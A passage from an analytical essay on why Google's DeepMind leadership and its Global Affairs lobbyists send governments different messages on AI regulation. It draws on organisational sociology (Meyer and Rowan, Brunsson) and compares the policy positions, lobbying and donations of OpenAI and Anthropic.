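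Google disputed this. A spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to California, that much of DeepMind's leadership would remain in London, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby also played down the change. In a comment that 赵 quotes, he said Hassabis had been acting as a statesman for AI for some time while Kavukcuoglu ran the research, so the new titles only made this official.

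Arguably, DeepMind has even been taking over Google's AI work. Pichai moved the model-building teams of Google Research into it in 2024 and has now put Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind veteran of 13 years, in charge of Gemini and its app. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Alphabet's chief executive, as Walker presumably does. On this view, the laboratory gave up some separateness for a central place in the company.

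Both sides are mostly talking about research and products, where Google's promise of autonomy may be sincere. That promise does not cover policy, which Pichai also left out when he listed Kavukcuoglu's duties. Mallaby's point is weaker for policy than for management. If Hassabis was already a part-time statesman, his new job gives him more time for that role, but until August he could speak to ministers as the person in charge of the laboratory he wanted them to regulate.

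Hassabis most likely kept his public voice, and perhaps strengthened it, while DeepMind lost some of its ability to form its own policy views. To form and promote such views, a laboratory needs people who study risks, people who turn the findings into proposals and an executive who will argue for them. Some of DeepMind's risk researchers have moved to Walker, and Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory.

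The fate of the second group would be the most revealing. As recently as May, Google was recruiting a specialist in London to help build up an "Executive Policy Engagement function" for the growing number of DeepMind executives who deal with governments. In July, Owen Larter still spoke to Axios as a member of DeepMind's own policy staff. It is not clear whether Larter's staff, or the rest of Tom Lue's legal and policy teams, were among the nontechnical teams that left in the reorganisation. If they were, the people who prepare Hassabis for his meetings with ministers may now work for Walker.

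## Whether the division between offices explains the two messages

The 2026 reorganisation moved some of DeepMind's safety staff into Global Affairs, but Hassabis remained free to write and speak about AI policy, so Google can still send governments two messages. The division between offices may not be why the messages differ, even though from 2023 to 2025 the calls for international oversight came mostly from DeepMind and the requests for lighter rules mostly from Walker's side of the company. One way to check is to compare Google with OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither of them belongs to a larger technology company.

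### How both messages could stand

Hassabis speaks mostly to ministers, journalists and scientists about where AI is heading. Walker's staff mostly answer officials and legislators who want comments on a specific text by a deadline. Few people follow both. A minister who hears Hassabis at a summit has little reason to read Google's comments to an American science agency, and the officials who sort those comments have no reason to look up his interviews.

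The statements also differ in status. If a legislator quotes Hassabis's July essay in support of compulsory tests, a Google lobbyist can truthfully answer that the company has not taken that position. Google still benefits from employing a famous scientist who takes the dangers seriously. Hassabis benefits too, because he has never had to defend Google's views on patent review.

Timing could also explain the two messages. An international inspectorate for AI would take many governments years to negotiate, whereas a state bill can create duties within months. Someone who sincerely wanted the inspectorate might still spend most of the working week on the bill.

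Finally, Google has rarely had to choose between the two messages. The Paris Call came closest to forcing a choice, and Google stayed out without explaining why. Google would find it harder to avoid taking a position on a bill containing Hassabis's compulsory test, because legislators would ask directly whether it supported the test.

A single office could produce the two messages in most of the same ways. One spokesperson can address different audiences, praise a distant treaty and wait for a vote that never takes place. Separate offices mainly help distinguish personal views from company positions, because different people can express them.

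### Decoupling and organised hypocrisy

Sociologists have studied this kind of separation since the 1970s. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, observed that organisations often adopt departments, programmes and written procedures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. A hospital or school without the expected structure would lose support. But the structure can interfere with the work, and outsiders' expectations may conflict with each other.

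Meyer and Rowan called the usual solution decoupling. An organisation keeps its official structure separate from its staff's daily work, and keeps parts of the structure separate from each other. Managers leave goals vague, delegate to professionals, inspect little and let colleagues settle conflicts informally. This avoids disputes and attracts support from a wider range of outsiders. They did not consider it fraudulent. They thought it depended on people assuming that their colleagues were acting in good faith, and that it might even bring out people's best efforts.

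The second half of that definition fits two offices that rarely have to reconcile their positions. The first half fits less well, because Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain gaps between official structure and daily work, whereas Hassabis's speeches and Google's filings are both public statements.

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson developed an idea closer to Google's case, now usually called organised hypocrisy. An organisation that faces incompatible demands can satisfy one group with what it says, another with what it formally decides and a third with what it does. Brunsson had already described this mechanism in an article, *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986).

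His main example was a Swedish town with money for only one large project. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked 44 possible investments and put a new school first. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school second to last. The school was not in the next budget, and the town built only one of the projects that were, a new town hall. Supporters of many other projects received only a promise or a decision.

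"Hypocrisy" here describes the organisation and doesn't imply that anyone is lying. Hassabis and Walker could both be sincere. Brunsson stressed that no individual has to be inconsistent, because departments with some independence can each say what they believe.

Brunsson found four ways to keep conflicting demands apart: by time, by issue, by audience and by department. The division between DeepMind and Global Affairs separates them by department, but Google's change of tone on AI risk after President Trump took office relied only on separation by time and audience. If Brunsson is right, Google could have sent two messages even with DeepMind and Global Affairs in one department.

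Brunsson went further and suggested that talk in one direction can make action in the opposite direction easier. He noted that a liberal Swedish government of the late 1970s nationalized more industry than the socialists had in the 44 years they governed before it. On this view, Hassabis's calls for oversight would help Walker win lighter rules by persuading officials that Google could be trusted. The filings show little sign of this. A lobbyist who wanted to use Hassabis's calls this way would probably have cited them, but Google's March 2025 response to the White House did not. The calls could still have made officials trust Google more without being cited.

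Brunsson studied local governments, whose members are supposed to disagree in public. A company normally tries to present one view. But he expected companies to behave more like governments as they depended more on the state. AI companies now want power lines, export licences and defence contracts from the state.

### The case that there is no conflict

The two messages may not conflict, and so may need no explanation, since a company can reasonably want strict global rules for the most dangerous systems and light rules for ordinary products. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short statement by its co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, combines these two positions. They wanted an international authority like the IAEA for systems above a high threshold of ability or computing power. Below it, they wanted companies and open-source projects to work without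 licences or audits, because they thought the risks of existing AI resembled those of other internet technologies.

Walker drew a similar line between frontier models and everyday AI in Frazier's interview, and did not want regulators of either to "micromanage the science". Amodei combined strictness and leniency differently in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted the US government to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, but for medicines developed with AI he worried more about slow regulators than about missed risks. So people with quite different views of regulation find it natural to be strict in some areas and lenient in others.

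A company could also oppose national rules because it prefers international ones. Hassabis argued in 2025 that if one country acts alone, its developers may fall behind less careful competitors abroad. Google's lobbyists have often argued that if countries set their own rules, a model sold everywhere may have to meet dozens of conflicting standards.

The distinction between more and less dangerous systems explains Google's opposition to a single "Department of AI" and its wish to leave chatbots mostly to existing law. It does not explain the March 2025 request for pre-emption of state laws on frontier models, because those are the systems for which Hassabis wanted international oversight.

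The preference for international rules has a different weakness. An international body usually needs national governments to enforce its standards, so national law is normally a step towards international rules. In 2023, Altman and his co-founders described a sequence in which companies would first adopt parts of the future regime voluntarily and individual countries would then put it into law. Someone who accepted that sequence would welcome a well-designed national law.

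State laws are a harder case. California cannot sign a treaty, and fifty versions of the same duty could make an international standard more difficult to apply. A supporter of strict global rules can therefore ask Congress to override state laws without contradiction, but only if similarly strong federal duties replace them. Asking Congress to remove the state laws first and decide on a replacement later is much harder to defend on this basis.

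The distinction by danger also suits the companies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on an OpenAI plan of the same name, called a focus on catastrophic risks both defensible and convenient. The focus is defensible because those risks would cause the worst harm, and convenient because it leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, which create most of the continuing compliance costs for a company that sells products. A company could therefore say it is focusing on the gravest dangers out of either sincere concern or self-interest.

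### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two explanations lead to different expectations about how a company behaves when its positions meet.

| Evidence | If the positions are compatible | If the company keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about state laws | It wants strong federal duties in place before Congress overrides the states | It wants the states overridden whatever replaces their laws |
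| A bill covering only the most capable models | It supports the bill, or suggests changes that keep the bill's force | It opposes the bill or stays silent |
| References between texts | Filings and executives' essays cite and explain each other | Each ignores the other |
| Money and effort | Some goes to the stricter proposal | Nearly all goes to the lighter one |
| Internal drafts | Someone checked the texts against each other | Nobody did, or someone noticed a conflict and left it |

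Google's record is mixed. In 2025 it asked for pre-emption together with a national framework, but the safety tests it proposed were voluntary, so federal law would have replaced state duties with something weaker. Google is not known to have endorsed the FRONTIER Act, and the white paper and Hassabis's essay do not refer to each other. But Hassabis spent months explaining his plan to governments and rival companies, which suggests it was not meant only for show. The internal drafts are not public.

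The division between offices therefore explains Google's two messages on frontier models in 2025 better than the view that the messages were compatible, though that view fits everyday AI better. By mid-2026 the two positions on frontier models were much closer, and the remaining gap could be an ordinary difference of degree between a cautious company and a bolder executive.

The transfer of the responsibility team should provide another test. If Google's filings from late 2026 on still leave out dangers such as deception by models, separate authorship will be a much weaker explanation for the omission.

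### OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders went further than Hassabis in 2023. In May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an authority that would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies could deploy a model. They also suggested leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. Hassabis was more tentative that October, when he put audits at the end of a long sequence.

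In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on documents showing that OpenAI had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. OpenAI had a defence, because the three founders had just written that existing systems did not need the kind of regulation they wanted for superintelligence, and the company could have been applying that principle in Europe.

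OpenAI's submission to the White House is harder to defend in this way. Chris Lehane (2025), then the company's vice president of global affairs, sent it on 13 March 2025, the same day Google answered. He complained of 781 AI bills in the states and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Companies that joined would receive protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable models that the governor had vetoed the year before. Like Google, OpenAI wanted relief for frontier models as well as everyday products.

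Strictly, this did not contradict the 2023 statement, which defined superintelligence as far more capable than AGI. Lehane wrote only that the industry was approaching AGI. But the statement also predicted that individual countries would introduce parts of the regime before an international authority existed. Two years later, when models were much stronger, the company proposed a voluntary partnership for developers.

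OpenAI therefore had a gap much like Google's without a parent company to cause it. DeepMind's separation from its owner therefore can't be the general explanation, but a division between offices still could be, because OpenAI also has a Global Affairs department. Specialists in government relations may ask for different things than founders and scientists do, wherever they work.

The two companies still differ in who had authority over the lobbyists. Hassabis is not known to have had any over Walker, so Google could have filed its 2025 response against his wishes. Altman, who had wanted strict rules, ran all of OpenAI and could have stopped Lehane's submission, so a lack of authority cannot explain the gap between OpenAI's two messages. Altman may have changed his mind, or decided that the new administration would not listen to a request for binding rules. Lehane opened his submission with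 a quotation from President Trump about American dominance in AI.

The two companies made similar requests on the same day, which also suggests that the audience influenced what they said. Both were answering a government that had said it disliked regulation, and both asked for what it was likely to grant.

The gap between OpenAI's formal proposals and Altman's own request narrowed in 2026 because both changed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), the June plan that Khan examined, was much stricter than OpenAI's 2025 submission. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before release. But the Center could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Altman's request had become milder. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that Altman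 now wanted an American-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and share technology with countries and companies that followed the rules. Neither proposal included the power to restrict deployment that Altman had proposed in 2023.

OpenAI also made pre-emption conditional. Congress would override state laws on frontier safety only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place, with California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as its foundation. Khan doubted that the framework would come first. Congress could override the states with a single clause, but the methods for measuring the gravest risks and the certified assessors did not yet exist. If Congress overrode the state laws first, there would be a period with no working state or federal rules.

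OpenAI took different positions on liability within a few months. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was backing an Illinois bill to protect frontier developers from liability for catastrophes, including those that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. In June, OpenAI wrote that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors" for severe harm. The word "blanket" leaves room for conditional protection, so the two positions may be technically compatible. But a member of Congress who read only the June plan would not have guessed that the company was supporting the Illinois bill. OpenAI took both positions itself, so a division between a laboratory and its owner could not have produced the difference.

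In his July article, a day after Hassabis published his essay, Lehane called its ideas "thoughtful" and cited them, together with Altman's proposal, as part of the case for federal legislation. Walker had not mentioned Hassabis to Frazier, so OpenAI's chief lobbyist did more to connect Hassabis's plan with legislation than Google's did. Separate offices may not have created the gap between Google's two messages, but they may make it easier for the company to leave it unexplained.

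### Anthropic

Anthropic's messages are closer together than Google's. In June 2026, Amodei proposed an aviation-style regime in which qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

Alongside the essay, the company published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in which Anthropic (2026) was more cautious about the power to block. It gave policymakers a range of options, from fines to a ban on further releases, and accepted that they might begin with something lighter. One option would require the agency to go to court for every penalty. Another would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as an incomplete evaluation or an evaluator's finding of serious risk, and not on its own judgement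 of a model's danger.

As at Google, the executive was firmer than the company. But the gap was much smaller, and Amodei's summary also included the weaker phrase "block or deter". In the essay, he also directed readers to the company's official proposal.

Anthropic differs most clearly from the other two companies on state laws. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026) reported that the company wanted Congress to leave those laws alone unless it passed a rigorous federal one. Anthropic's framework made pre-emption compatible with strong regulation by requiring federal rules at least as strong as the strictest measures it had proposed. Even then, Congress would override the states only on the specific functions it had taken over, and compliance with federal law would not protect a company from being sued under state law. Anthropic also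 opposed the Illinois liability bill that OpenAI supported.

Anthropic's earlier record is less clear. Just Security compared the responses to the 2025 White House consultation and found that pre-emption of state laws was a recurring theme, along with energy and export controls. The respondents included Anthropic, but also think tanks, a business lobby and a news industry association, so the theme is weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted.

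Amodei acknowledged that until 2026 Anthropic had asked for much less than its warnings might suggest. It expected AI to become capable of helping to kill millions of people, yet it campaigned mainly for laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. He explained that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. That is a reasonable argument, though a company that wanted credit for its warnings without the burden of regulation could have made it too. Anthropic's later conduct supports Amodei's explanation, because the company asked for binding rules when it judged that the danger had become concrete.

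Anthropic's lobbying disclosures neither confirm nor contradict its public position, because they list subjects and sums but not what its lobbyists asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put its spending at more than $3.5 million in the first half of the year, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials from the White House, Commerce and the Treasury. Their subjects included defence procurement and AI in health care, which have more to do with sales than with catastrophic risk. Some of the activity was an emergency response to the June export-control order.

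Anthropic's political donations are better evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the $20 million would go to Public First, which supports congressional candidates who want AI safety rules. An opposing group planned to spend $125 million on candidates who wanted lighter regulation. The gift may also have improved Anthropic's reputation or inconvenienced its competitors, but it put the company's money behind the position its chief executive takes in public.

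Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a parent company, yet OpenAI had a wide gap between its messages and Anthropic had a narrow one. The division between DeepMind and Global Affairs therefore cannot be the only cause of a gap like Google's, and Anthropic shows that a company under similar competitive pressure can keep its messages fairly consistent. The division could still have widened Google's gap or made it last longer.

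### The limits of three cases

To find out how much the division contributed, we would need a different comparison, with companies such as Microsoft and Meta, whose AI laboratories are also part of a larger business. If the executives and lobbyists within each company asked for the same things, Google's division would look less important, because a similar structure would have produced a single message elsewhere.

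The three companies also have different interests. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more directly on their models than Google does, and Google might have asked for narrower rules than Hassabis wanted even if one office had written everything. The executives also differed in ambition. Hassabis and Altman proposed worldwide institutions that no single legislature could create, whereas Amodei asked for an American agency, which is much easier to turn into a company proposal. Anthropic may have been consistent partly because its chief executive asked for something Congress could pass.

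The three cases are also not independent. The companies answered the same consultation in 2025, their leaders discussed common standards at the same G7 meeting in 2026, and all of them faced the alarm in Washington that June. Hassabis told Axios that the other laboratory heads broadly agreed with him about where the industry needed to go. When companies' positions move together under shared pressure, it is hard to isolate the effect of internal structure.

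Almost everything known about the three companies' positions comes from finished texts. An early draft of Google's 2025 response with DeepMind's comments could show what the published version cannot, such as whether anyone at DeepMind saw the request on state laws before Google sent it.
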